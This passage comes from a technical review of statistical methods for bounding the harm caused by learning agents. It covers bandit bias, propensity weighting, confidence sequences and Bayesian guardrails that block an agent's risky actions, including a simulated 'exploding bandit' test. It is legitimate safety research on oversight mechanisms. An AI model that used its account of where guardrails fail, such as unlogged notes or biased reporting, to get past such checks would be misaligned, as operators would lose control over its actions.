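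Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" and expect real harm if doctors adopt it. Supporters of giving extra weight to harm appeal to the maxim "first, do no harm". Sarvet and Stensrud reply that medical ethics requires due care, and that doctors routinely accept a new treatment that works as well on average as the old one, even though some patients would have done better on the old one.

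*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) defends counterfactual utility against an objection by Gelman and Mikhaeil about Russian roulette with two guns, one that kills with probability 1/6 and one with probability 1/7. If the guns' outcomes are independent and a life saved by choosing the safer gun counts half as much as one saved by choosing the other, the rule picks the more dangerous gun. Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers look reasonable if the "safer" option is a judge's demand for cash bail, which slightly lowers the chance of rearrest but restricts people's freedom. But they also note that an ordinary utility function can favour the riskier option if the safer one has serious enough drawbacks. The bail example therefore doesn't show that a judge needs counterfactuals.

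### A cycle among three treatments

With more than two treatments, counting the people who are better or worse off can produce contradictory advice. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows this with an invented tuberculosis example. It ranks six outcomes from worst to best: death, extensively drug-resistant disease, multidrug-resistant disease, latent disease, a cure with side effects, and a cure without side effects.

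With no treatment, one sixth of patients die and five sixths keep latent disease. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave the other half with extensively resistant disease. Weak antibiotics cure one sixth without side effects and leave five sixths with multidrug-resistant disease.

Compare strong antibiotics with no treatment. The half whom the antibiotics cure are better off whatever would have happened to them otherwise. The other half end up with extensively resistant disease, which is an improvement only for those who would have died, at most one sixth of all patients. So between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients are better off. The same reasoning gives the other comparisons:

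| Comparison | Share better off with the first option |
|---|---|
| Strong antibiotics or no treatment | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| Weak antibiotics or strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| No treatment or weak antibiotics | 2/3 to 5/6 |

A doctor who always prefers the option that leaves more people better off would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment. This happens because escaping death and escaping nausea count as equal benefits. Such cycles can't occur when there are only two possible outcomes and harm and benefit are weighted equally.

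Sawant and Stensrud recommend giving each outcome a score and comparing average scores, which always yields a consistent ranking of the options. But that ranking depends on the scores chosen. If the six outcomes score 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. Another of their scales puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and a third reverses that order, although both rank the outcomes the same way. This method still requires a difficult judgement about how much worse death is than resistant disease, but the scores make that judgement explicit.

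Koch and colleagues reply that counterfactual preferences are consistent when stated over complete sets of potential outcomes, meaning what would happen to a person under every available treatment. They prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. The cycle appears when treatments are compared two at a time, because the alternative used to judge harm then changes from one comparison to the next.

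One way to avoid a cycle is to measure harm against a single baseline. If the baseline is no treatment, strong antibiotics rank at least as high as no treatment, and weak ones rank last. If the baseline is strong antibiotics, weak ones rank at least as high as strong ones, and no treatment ranks no higher than either. Each ranking is consistent, but whether weak antibiotics beat no treatment depends on the baseline.

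A consistent preference may still not be measurable. Koch and colleagues explain that experiments can identify the average value of a counterfactual preference only if the preference is a sum of separate scores, one for each potential outcome. Counting deaths caused twice as heavily as deaths prevented can't be written as such a sum, so even a doctor who can defend that weighting may be able to find only a range for its average value.

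### Hidden confounders in a series of decisions

Many harms follow from a series of decisions, and the worst-case limits widen quickly as the series gets longer. If doctors give a drug at half of all visits, independently each time, only one patient in 32 gets it at every one of five visits. The limits on the harm rate from giving it at every visit are then about 97 percentage points apart, compared with 50 points for a single visit.

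Analysts usually avoid such wide ranges by assuming that the records contain every confounder. Namkoong and colleagues show that this assumption can lead to serious errors. They use Γ (gamma) for the largest factor by which hidden information can change the odds of an action. If Γ is 1, it has no influence.

In a medical version of their example, half of all patients are robust and always recover, the other half are frail and never do, and the drug has no effect. The records don't show who is robust. With Γ = 2, doctors might give the drug to robust patients at 59% of visits and to frail ones at 41%. After ten visits, robust patients outnumber frail ones by 2⁵ = 32 to 1 among those who always got the drug. The recovery rate in the records is then 97% for patients who always took the drug and 3% for those who never did. The true rate is 50% with or without the drug, and more data won't correct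 the error.

The problem is much smaller if hidden information affects only one decision. For example, an emergency doctor may rely partly on unrecorded impressions when deciding whether to start antibiotics, and the team then follows a protocol based on recorded measurements. A simple worst-case calculation allows for hidden information making every outcome look worse at once. Namkoong and colleagues also require probabilities to sum to one, so anything that makes some outcomes more likely must make others less likely.

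They tested this on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with a true Γ of 5 for the first decision. Their limits supported the correct conclusion, that starting antibiotics at once was better, for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while the simple calculation supported it only up to 1.75. In a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children, with no hidden confounding, the corresponding values were 2.78 and 1.32. Γ can't be determined from the data, so Namkoong and colleagues advise choosing it with experts, such as the doctors who made the decisions.

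Alvarez and Ferrando restrict how long a hidden factor lasts rather than how strong it is. In their model, a brief flare-up may influence both today's treatment and the patient's condition at the next visit, but it has no direct effect after that. They compute the best and worst cases for the last decision, then work backward to the first, using each result to compute the one before it. They prove that the resulting bounds are sharp.

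The HIV example has two visits, with hidden confounding only at the first, and measures success by the count of one type of immune cell. Patients treated at both visits have an average count of 130.18 if their viral load is low at the second visit and 162.83 if it is high. Half of all patients went untreated at the first visit, so nobody knows what their viral load would have been after treatment. The average for always treating therefore lies between 140.1 and 156.4, a range of about 16, which is half the difference between the two averages. No other fixed plan can exceed 134.9, so always treating is the best fixed plan despite the hidden confounding.

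These bounds assume unlimited data, and they may fail if the hidden factor persists, as chronic frailty does. The same problem would arise with an AI agent whose unlogged notes influence successive steps.

Another of the paper's examples shows that a rule based on the worst case can favour a treatment partly because earlier doctors used it more often. Among patients with a medium reading on a blood marker, 70% got intensive treatment and 30% got standard treatment. At face value, standard treatment did better, scoring 0.68 against 0.62 on a scale where 1 is best. But in the worst case, standard treatment scores 0.48 and intensive treatment scores 0.55. Fewer patients had standard treatment, so more of its outcomes are missing and its worst case is lower.

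## Statistical theory for data gathered by a learning agent

Worst-case limits assume the analyst knows the harm rate among people who got the action. An agent that learns as it goes can misjudge even that rate, because its early results determine how much data it collects later.

### Two opposite errors from one set of records

Suppose an action causes harm 20% of the time. An agent tries it once. If the trial causes harm, the agent never tries the action again; otherwise, it tries the action once more. It then estimates the harm rate as the number of harms divided by the number of trials.

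| Results | Probability | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, then dropped | 20% | 100% |
| No harm, then harm | 16% | 50% |
| No harm twice | 64% | 0% |

The average estimate is 0.2 × 100% + 0.16 × 50% = 28%, which is higher than the true rate of 20%. But among the actions that the agent kept after the first trial, the average is 0.2 × 50% = 10%, half the true rate.

The average over all actions is too high because a harmful first trial is an action's whole record, while a harmless one is averaged with a second trial. The average for the kept actions is too low because the agent keeps only actions whose first trial was harmless, and those first trials still count in the denominator. The second trials alone give the correct 20%.

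Dividing total harms by total trials across all the actions also gives the correct rate here. A hundred such actions produce 180 trials and 36 harms on average, and 36/180 is 20%. But if the actions had different harm rates, the safer ones would get more trials, and the pooled rate would understate the rate of a typical action.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the first of these errors the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Learners who repeat what has worked become biased against risky and unfamiliar options, because they rarely go back to correct a bad first impression. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but also keeps learners with bad options for longer.

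An agent can underestimate an action's value even if it never drops the action completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner sees two payoffs from an option with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes ten more samples if the first two average above zero and only one more if they don't. The final average is −0.14 in expectation, and 59% of learners end up with an average below zero. The bias disappears as the number of samples grows.

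Bayesian learners, who combine the data with a prior belief, avoid only part of the problem. Suppose harm rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and an agent that knows this drops actions by the same rule as before. It estimates a harm rate of 67% for the half of actions that harm on the first trial, 50% for the one-sixth that first harm on the second, and 25% for the rest. These estimates average 50%, which is the true average, but more of them are above 50% than below. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners' beliefs are always correct on average, and that with normally distributed priors and payoffs, most learners end up too pessimistic if they sample more after good results.

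### Which way the bias runs

Most of the theory is about rewards. If a harmless trial earns a reward of 1 and a harmful one earns 0, the estimated harm rate is 1 minus the average reward, so underestimating the reward means overestimating the harm rate.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the average observed reward of every option is biased low, or at best unbiased, under two conditions. First, a better record for an option must never make the agent less likely to pick it. Second, when the agent doesn't pick an option, that option's results must not affect which other option it picks. Many standard algorithms meet both conditions, so the data they collect tend to overstate the harm of each action.

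This result holds when the analyst decides in advance which action to report on and how many rounds to run. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) showed in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that the direction of the bias can reverse if earlier results also determine when the experiment ends or which action the analyst reports on.

| What depends on earlier results | Typical rule | Estimated reward | Estimated harm |
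|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Try actions with good records more often | Too low | Too high |
| Stopping | Stop once the record looks good | Too high | Too low |
| Choosing | Report on the action with the best record | Too high | Too low |

When all three operate together, the bias can go either way.

The stopping rule alone can greatly change the estimated harm rate. If the true rate is 20%, a tester who stops at the first harmless trial will report 11% on average, while a safety monitor who stops at the first harm will report 40% on average. Choosing which action to report can also bias the estimate. Suppose ten actions all have a harm rate of 20% and the agent tries each one five times. There is a 98% chance that at least one action causes no harm in its five trials, in which case an analyst who reports on the action with the best record will report a harm rate of zero.

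Shin and colleagues also give a formula for the bias:

bias = −(covariance of the estimate and the number of trials) / (expected number of trials)

In the first example, high estimates of harm go with short records, so the covariance is negative (−0.144). Dividing 0.144 by the expected number of trials, 1.8, gives the 8 percentage points by which the agent overestimated the harm.

The 10% figure for the actions kept in use needs a different theory, because which actions were kept depends on how the trials turned out. *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) describes a company that tests prototypes and accepts each one as soon as its average revenue crosses a threshold. The revenue estimates are too high on average over all prototypes, but too low on average among those that never reach the threshold.

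The same mathematics applies if the company measures harm and bans an action once its observed harm rate exceeds a threshold. On average, the company's records overstate harm. But they understate the harm from actions it never banned, which are the ones people go on using.

### How large the bias is

The size of the bias depends on how strongly the agent reacts to its results. UCB1, a standard algorithm for choosing among actions, picks the action with the highest value of

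average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of the current round and n is how often the agent has tried the action. The second term is a bonus for actions with few trials.

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, measure the bias in units of the standard error, the typical sampling error of an average. Over T rounds of UCB1, the bias measured this way shrinks only as 1/√(log T) for every action that isn't the single best one. Going from a thousand rounds to a million reduces it by about 30%.

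This bias matters most for actions that tie for best. Each gets a large share of the trials, which would normally make its average very precise, but the bias remains close in size to the standard error. Clearly worse actions get so few trials that the lack of data is the bigger problem, and when a single action is best, its average has almost no bias.

Wang and colleagues give an example with three actions tied for best, 1,000 rounds and normally distributed rewards. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly concludes that an action's reward is below its true value 6.8% of the time, and still does so 6.6% of the time after 10,000 rounds. When lower reward means more harm, these errors are false alarms that make the action look more harmful than it is. A test in the other direction would wrongly conclude that the action is safer than it is only about 3.2% of the time. The two distortions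 largely cancel in ordinary two-sided intervals.

More exploration reduces the bias but increases regret. For the family of algorithms that includes UCB1, the standardised bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the regret, so halving it takes about four times the regret. If the reward is the absence of harm, the regret is the number of extra harms the agent causes by trying less safe actions.

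Researchers often leave this bias unmeasured. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 health studies of designs that shift patients between treatments as results come in. Where each measure was relevant, 26 of 32 studies calculated the chance of detecting a real effect, but only 8 of 35 measured the bias of the estimates and 5 of 12 checked how often their intervals contained the true value. Dose-finding trials have a similar bias because a harmful early result changes the next dose.

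### Weighting trials by their propensity

An agent that sometimes retries an action after a bad result can correct the bias. Suppose the agent retries with probability 1/4 after a harmful first trial. Each of these retries counts four times, because only a quarter of the possible retries take place. The estimate is the weighted number of harms divided by two, because there are always two rounds. If the agent does not retry, the second round counts as zero.

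| Results | Probability | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No harm twice | 64% | 0% |
| No harm, then harm | 16% | (0 + 1)/2 = 50% |
| Harm, no retry | 15% | (1 + 0)/2 = 50% |
| Harm, then a harmless retry | 4% | (1 + 0)/2 = 50% |
| Harm, then a harmful retry | 1% | (1 + 4)/2 = 250% |

The average is now 35% × 50% + 1% × 250% = 20%, the true rate. Without the weights it would be 26%.

This method, inverse-propensity weighting, gives each trial a weight of 1 divided by the probability that the agent would make it. It works because each round contributes 20% on average, whatever happened before. After a harm, for example, the second round contributes 1/4 × 4 × 20% = 20%. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, point out that the fixed denominator is essential. A plain average divides by the number of trials, which depends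 on the results. Similar weights can also be used to choose a new policy from old data.

The estimate of 250% is impossible for a harm rate, and its variance grows as retries become rarer. If e is the probability of a retry, the variance is 0.07 + 0.01/e.

| Probability of a retry | Weight | Largest possible estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 28 points |
| 1/4 | 4 | 250% | 33 points |
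| 1/100 | 100 | 5,050% | 103 points |
| 1/10,000 | 10,000 | 500,050% | 1,000 points |

In the last row the estimate is still unbiased, but only because one run in 250,000 gives an absurdly high number. The other runs average 18%. If the agent never retries, weighting cannot help because there are no retries to weight, which is the overlap problem again.

Uncertainty can be hard to quantify even when propensities are moderate. Hadad and colleagues consider two equally good treatments that each get half the trials in the first half of an experiment, after which the one that looks better gets 90%. A treatment that looks better by luck gets more trials, so its weighted estimate is more precise than it would have been had it looked worse. The estimates therefore follow a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution, and the usual interval based on a normal distribution is wrong.

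They therefore add a second set of weights, which generally give less weight to rounds with low propensities. They also subtract a prediction of each outcome without introducing bias, even if the prediction is poor. The aim is to make the variance predictable, so that ordinary confidence intervals become accurate in long experiments.

The second set of weights brings back some bias. In the example with a retry probability of 1/100, counting each round in proportion to its propensity lowers the standard deviation from 103 points to 40, but raises the average estimate to 27.8%, almost as bad as the original 28%. With only two rounds, the reduction in spread doesn't justify the added bias. In a long experiment the bias fades, provided that the agent keeps trying the action often enough and somebody has recorded the propensities.

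Weighting can also be worse than using the plain average. *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) considers an agent that tests two equally good actions for a while and then mostly uses whichever looked better. If the test phase is a tiny share of a long run, the plain average is normally distributed as usual, but the weighted average isn't. If the test phase takes up half the run, neither average is normally distributed.

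### Limits that hold whenever one looks

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is meant for someone who decides in advance when to calculate it. Anyone who recalculates it after every trial will almost certainly see it exclude the true rate at least once if the trials go on long enough. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% probability that every one of them contains the true rate.

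The usual way to build one relies on an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If a gambler starts with $1, makes only fair bets and can't go into debt, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. This is because, if the gambler stops on reaching $20, fair bets leave the average fortune at $1 at most, so 20 × (chance of reaching $20) can't exceed 1.

Now pick a candidate harm rate p and set up bets that would be fair if p were the true rate. Choose another rate q to bet on. Each time the agent tries the action, multiply the money by q/p if there is harm and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if there isn't. If p is correct, the average multiplier is

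p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1

so the bet is fair. If the money ever reaches $20, rule out p. The true rate gets ruled out with a probability of at most 5%, however long the betting goes on. The rates that remain at each moment form a confidence sequence.

The result depends on q. One simple choice is to spread the first dollar evenly over all values of q between 0 and 1. After n trials with h harms, the money is then

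1 / [(n + 1) × (probability of exactly h harms in n trials if the rate is p)]

After 100 trials with 20 harms, the harm rates not yet ruled out run from about 9% to 35%. An ordinary interval would run from about 13% to 29%, so being able to check the data at any time makes the interval about 60% wider.

For the software agent with 300 changes and no outages, this method gives an upper limit of 2.9%, compared with 1% from the rule of three. Betting the whole dollar on q = 0 also gives a 1% limit, and that limit also holds at every moment. But the first outage would lose the whole dollar, and the limit could never improve after that.

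Confidence sequences remain valid when someone checks the results early or stops because they look good. They also remain valid when the agent's earlier results determine whether it tries the action again, because each bet is fair regardless of what came before it. In the first example, an agent that drops the action after one harm gets a range of 2.5% to 100%, and one that sees two harmless trials gets 0 to 87%. Both ranges contain the true rate of 20%, but they are too wide to be much use.

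The guarantee covers one action chosen in advance. Someone who runs ten confidence sequences and reports only on the safest-looking action could be wrong up to 50% of the time. Raising the threshold from $20 to $200 keeps the chance of any error among the ten below 5%, but widens the ranges.

A confidence sequence can't make up for missing overlap. If the agent never tries an action, there are no bets, the money stays at $1 and the range stays at 0 to 100%.

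### Rerunning the agent in simulation

Always-valid intervals tend to be wide because they allow for every way of collecting the data. An analyst who knows which algorithm collected the data can often get narrower intervals. In *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) take a candidate value for an action's average reward and rerun the algorithm many times on data simulated with that value. They rule the value out if the average observed in the real experiment looks unusual among the simulated averages.

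This works for UCB algorithms, which inverse-propensity weighting can't handle because they choose each action with probability 0 or 1 in every round. In tests that included real survey data, the intervals were up to 50% narrower than those from other methods. The simulation also needs values for the other actions. Using their observed averages can give the wrong error rate when actions are tied, so Cho and colleagues deliberately set those values somewhat too high. Their guarantee applies only to long experiments in which the agent never permanently stops trying any action.

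An operator may care more about the total harm a learning agent would do if it ran again than about single actions. Two runs of the same agent can differ greatly, so the average from one run is an unreliable estimate, and the standard formula for its uncertainty can fail. In *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026) use the recorded data to fit a simulator of the environment and run the agent in it repeatedly. They then widen the resulting uncertainty interval to allow for errors in the simulator.

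Their method can also estimate how a different learning agent would have done, as long as the analyst can run that agent in the simulator and the original agent explored enough. In an environment modelled on a Ugandan trial of payments for answering phone surveys, their intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, while intervals from standard methods often contained it too rarely. But the researchers assume that each action's rewards keep the same distribution throughout.

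### When harm rates change

Suppose an action is harmless for 300 trials and a software update then raises its harm rate to 10%. The confidence sequence has already ruled out every rate above 2.9%, so it now excludes the true rate. The bets were fair only if the rate stayed the same.

*The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) studies how to estimate the current difference in reward between each action and a reference action when rewards drift. It assumes a known limit on how fast rewards can change. Under this assumption, old data become less useful at a known rate, and the agent has to keep collecting new data about every action.

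That adds regret even if the same action is best throughout. An agent that only had to earn high rewards could keep taking that action, but one that must also estimate how bad the alternatives currently are has to keep trying them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the extra regret grows as 1/w² for intervals of width w if nothing changes, and as 1/w³ if rewards drift steadily and the intervals are narrow. Halving the width quadruples the extra regret in the first case and multiplies it by eight in the second. If the alternatives are harmful, part of that regret is harm that the agent causes only to keep its estimates up to date.

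The agent can explore less when rewards are easy to predict. Sahu and Wells extend their algorithm to do this while its forecasts are accurate, and the worst-case guarantee still holds. But the algorithm relies on an assumed limit on how fast rewards can change, and an agent can't in general learn a stricter limit without extra exploration. Even when rewards are constant, an agent with low regret may not collect enough recent data to rule out faster change, and its intervals may then have to stay wide.

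## Bayesian upper bounds on the probability of harm

An analyst who uses Bayes' rule doesn't have to reweight an agent's trials, as long as the record contains everything the agent based its choices on. The analyst starts with a prior probability for each theory, set before seeing any data. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the record under that theory, then rescales the products to add up to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of each theory given the data.

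Suppose an action causes harm either 10% or 50% of the time, and the analyst considers both rates equally likely. The agent tries the action once, causes harm and never tries it again. Harm was five times as likely under the 50% rate, so the odds are now 5 to 1 in favour of that rate. The agent's decision to stop doesn't change these odds, because the agent would have stopped after causing harm whichever rate was correct.

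The same holds for longer records. If the agent's choice depends only on the record so far, the factor for that choice is the same under every theory and cancels out, as in the two-worlds proof.

The factor no longer cancels if something outside the record influenced the choice. For example, an operator might quietly hold back changes she knows are dangerous. The fact that the agent applied a change is then evidence that it is safe, and an analyst who doesn't know about the operator will underestimate the risk of the changes she held back.

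### Why an agent's own choices are not evidence

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat its own choice as evidence. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, imagine two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's choices correctly learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It treats this choice as if the expert had made it and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%.

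The same mistake can make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose half of all unusual code changes would cause an outage. Engineers who knew the system well applied 90% of the harmless ones and 10% of the dangerous ones, for reasons they never wrote down. A change that an engineer applied therefore has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If an agent without the engineers' knowledge applies an unusual change, the chance is still 50%, but the agent will estimate it at 10% if it treats its own choices like theirs.

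Ortega and colleagues' solution is to treat the agent's own action as an intervention, meaning something imposed on the system from outside. The posterior is then proportional to a different product:

Someone else's action: prior × P(action | theory) × P(outcome | theory, action)

The agent's own action: prior × P(outcome | theory, action)

The agent still learns from what its action does, but not from the fact that it chose the action.

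Ortega and colleagues show the difference with five options, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best option 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an agent that imitates the expert tries option 3 and gets nothing. This should cut the odds that option 3, rather than any other given option, is the best to a third of what they were. But if the agent also counts its own choice as evidence, it multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so they double overall even though the trial failed.

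In one run of 20 rounds, an agent that made this mistake chose option 3 nineteen times, although option 1 was the best. In another run it settled on option 2, and in a third it found option 1. In all three runs with the correction, the agent ended up choosing option 1 most of the time.

The correction isn't needed if the agent sees everything the expert saw. Standard reinforcement learning also avoids the problem, because it doesn't treat the agent's own policy as something to predict. The problem arises with models trained to predict other people's actions, including language models. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) notes that a model that can predict an expert's actions usually doesn't make an equally capable agent. More recordings of experts don't solve the problem, because they still leave out what the experts knew.

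### A bound for independent data

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use posteriors to design a guardrail, a check that blocks an action if its risk might be too high. In their framework, a theory assigns probabilities to everything the system might observe and gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. There may be infinitely many theories, as long as one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. They assume that one of the theories is true and has a prior greater than zero.

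The first result applies when observations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and no two theories make identical predictions about the data. The posterior of the true theory then approaches 1. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the risk it predicts, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's risk as the upper limit. This limit is valid once the true theory has the highest posterior, because any other theory can then have the largest product only if it predicts a higher risk.

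How long this takes depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. Suppose an action's true harm rate is 0.1% and a rival theory with the same prior puts it at 1%. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the true theory then grows on average by

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.0067

per trial, so it takes about 1,000 trials to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. But the theorem promises only that the limit becomes valid eventually, and an operator can't tell from the data whether that has happened yet. It also doesn't cover an agent whose policy changes as it learns, because the data then don't come from one fixed distribution.

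### Bounds without independence

For data that aren't independent, Bengio and colleagues prove that 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

For example, suppose the true harm rate is 20%, the only rival theory puts it at 60%, and each theory has a posterior of 1/2. The number starts at 2. If the next trial causes harm, the true theory's posterior falls to 1/4 and the number rises to 4. If the trial is harmless, the posterior rises to 2/3 and the number falls to 1.5. The average is

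0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2

so the number stays the same on average. This is true whatever happened before and whichever action the agent picks next, so the argument doesn't need independence.

Ville's inequality, the limit on a gambler's chance of getting rich from fair bets, then applies. The number has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

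posterior of the true theory ≥ δ × prior of the true theory

at every moment, however long the agent runs. If the prior is 0.01 and δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory's posterior never falls below 0.0005.

Bengio and colleagues derive two limits on the true risk from this. The weak bound is

true risk ≤ (largest product of posterior and predicted risk) / (δ × prior of the true theory)

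The bound holds because the largest product is at least the true theory's product, which is at least δ × prior × true risk.

The strong bound is the highest risk predicted by any theory on a list of plausible theories. With theories ranked by posterior, the list includes each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory stays on the list at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, because the combined posterior can't exceed 1.

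### Three theories about one change

Suppose the software agent from the outage example wants to apply an unfamiliar change. There are three theories about it, each with a prior of at least 0.01, and these are their current posteriors:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted risk of an outage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly harmless | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.00095 |
| Slightly risky | 0.0494 | 0.01 | 0.000494 |
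| Dangerous | 0.0006 | 0.9 | 0.00054 |

The products add up to an average predicted risk of about 0.2%. The rule for independent data picks the nearly harmless theory, which has the largest product, and so gives a limit of 0.1%.

With α just under 0.0005, the strong bound is 90%, because the dangerous theory's posterior of 0.0006 keeps it on the list. The weak bound is 0.00095/0.0005 = 1.9, or 190%, which is useless because no probability can exceed 100%. For the weak bound to be 5%, every product would have to be at most 0.000025, so a theory with a posterior of 0.95 would have to predict a risk below about 0.003%.

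Someone who trusts the prior should give the dangerous theory a 0.06% chance of being true and put the overall risk of the change at 0.2%, even though the limit is 90%. The strong bound is for someone who trusts the prior less and assumes only that the true theory started with a probability of at least 1%. A posterior of 0.06% isn't low enough to rule out such a theory at the 95% level.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, instead propose a guardrail that averages over the theories. They worry that ordinary training can lead a neural network to put all its confidence in one of several equally good explanations. If two theories are equally likely and only one predicts harm, the average is high enough to block the action. But averaging gives little weight to an unlikely theory that predicts disaster. In the example, a guardrail that blocks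 risks above 5% would allow the change under the average but block it under the strong bound. An operator who uses the average can be more cautious by lowering the threshold, for example to 0.1%, but the right threshold then depends on how good the prior is.

### Why the bound may never tighten

Suppose that the operator uses the strong bound and blocks the change, and that the nearly harmless theory and the dangerous one differ only in what would happen if somebody applied the change. Everything the agent observes from then on is equally likely under both theories, so the odds between them stay at 0.95 to 0.0006. If later data rule out the slightly risky theory, the dangerous theory's posterior rises to 0.00063. The bound stays at 90% however many other changes the agent applies safely.

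Bengio and colleagues don't state this result, but it follows from their definitions. It is the two-worlds argument in Bayesian form. If the change were applied once without an outage, the dangerous theory's posterior would fall to about 0.00006 and the limit would fall from 90% to 1%, but the guardrail blocks that trial.

Bengio and colleagues' paper contains a related example, in which two theories disagree about the first observation and agree about every later one. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and gives the first observation a probability of 5%, while its rival gives it a probability of 100%. If that observation occurs, the true theory's posterior falls to about 0.0005 and stays there. They use this kind of example to show that their guarantee about the true theory's posterior can't be improved in general.

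The upper bound can fall without a dangerous trial if the theories connect the blocked action to permitted ones. If the theory that predicts harm also predicted small faults in changes the agent does apply, the absence of those faults would count against it. Someone could also try the change on an isolated copy of the system. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because simple theories can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest learning from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

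### A test with an exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulation where an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first. Because the actions share features, the reward from one also provides information about the others.

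Each reward includes random noise, and if the reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit "explodes" and the episode ends. The actions with the highest rewards are therefore also the most dangerous, much as profit can conflict with safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every action. The experiment included 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and varied the risk above which the guardrail rejected an action.

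For comparison, one guardrail was given the true theory. It allowed almost no deaths with a strict risk threshold, but deaths were common when the threshold was 10%. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death 25 times dies with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. Even a perfect estimate of each action's risk can't make an episode safe if the threshold is too high.

The guardrail that used the average prediction also prevented all deaths when the threshold was strict. At higher thresholds, the agent died often and generally earned less than under the cheating guardrail.

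The results for the strong bound depended heavily on α. With α close to 0, the guardrail kept many theories on its list and rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. This looser guardrail increased the reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 10%, early deaths began to reduce it. For intermediate values of α, the results were similar to those for the average prediction, and neither guardrail was consistently better. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the strong bound with a low α, even though the data weren't independent.

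The simulation doesn't show that the guaranteed version of the strong bound is practical. With a prior of 1/1,024 on each list, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001. The guarantee therefore covers only the most cautious settings, in which the agent can do very little.

In another test, an agent chose actions at random, with no rejections or deaths. For large values of α, the strong bound was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually made the bound too low. The high overall success rate came from less dangerous actions, whose risk is easier to overestimate. An operator who checked only that rate would miss the failures on dangerous actions, which matter most.

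### How much prior weight the true theory has

The cut-off in the strong bound depends on the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody knows. If an operator sets α at 0.0005 because that prior seems to be at least 0.01, but its actual value is 0.001, the chance that the bound fails could be as high as 50% instead of 5%. If the prior is 0.0005 or less, there is no guarantee.

Including more theories makes it more likely that the true one is among them, but leaves less prior weight for each. Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a prior that falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to describe a theory. If the prior halves with each bit, a theory that takes 100 bits to describe has a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰. A 95% guarantee would then need a cut-off of about 4 × 10⁻³², so the guardrail would have to take extremely unlikely theories into account.

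This is less of a problem when the agent can test the theories. Suppose again that an action has a true harm rate of 0.1% and a rival theory puts it at 1%. If both theories have the same prior, it takes about 1,100 trials on average to push the rival's posterior below a cut-off of 0.0005, and about 10,700 to push it below 4 × 10⁻³². The second cut-off is smaller by a factor of about 10²⁸, but reaching it takes only about ten times as much data. If two theories differ only on an action the agent avoids, no amount of data it collects will distinguish them.

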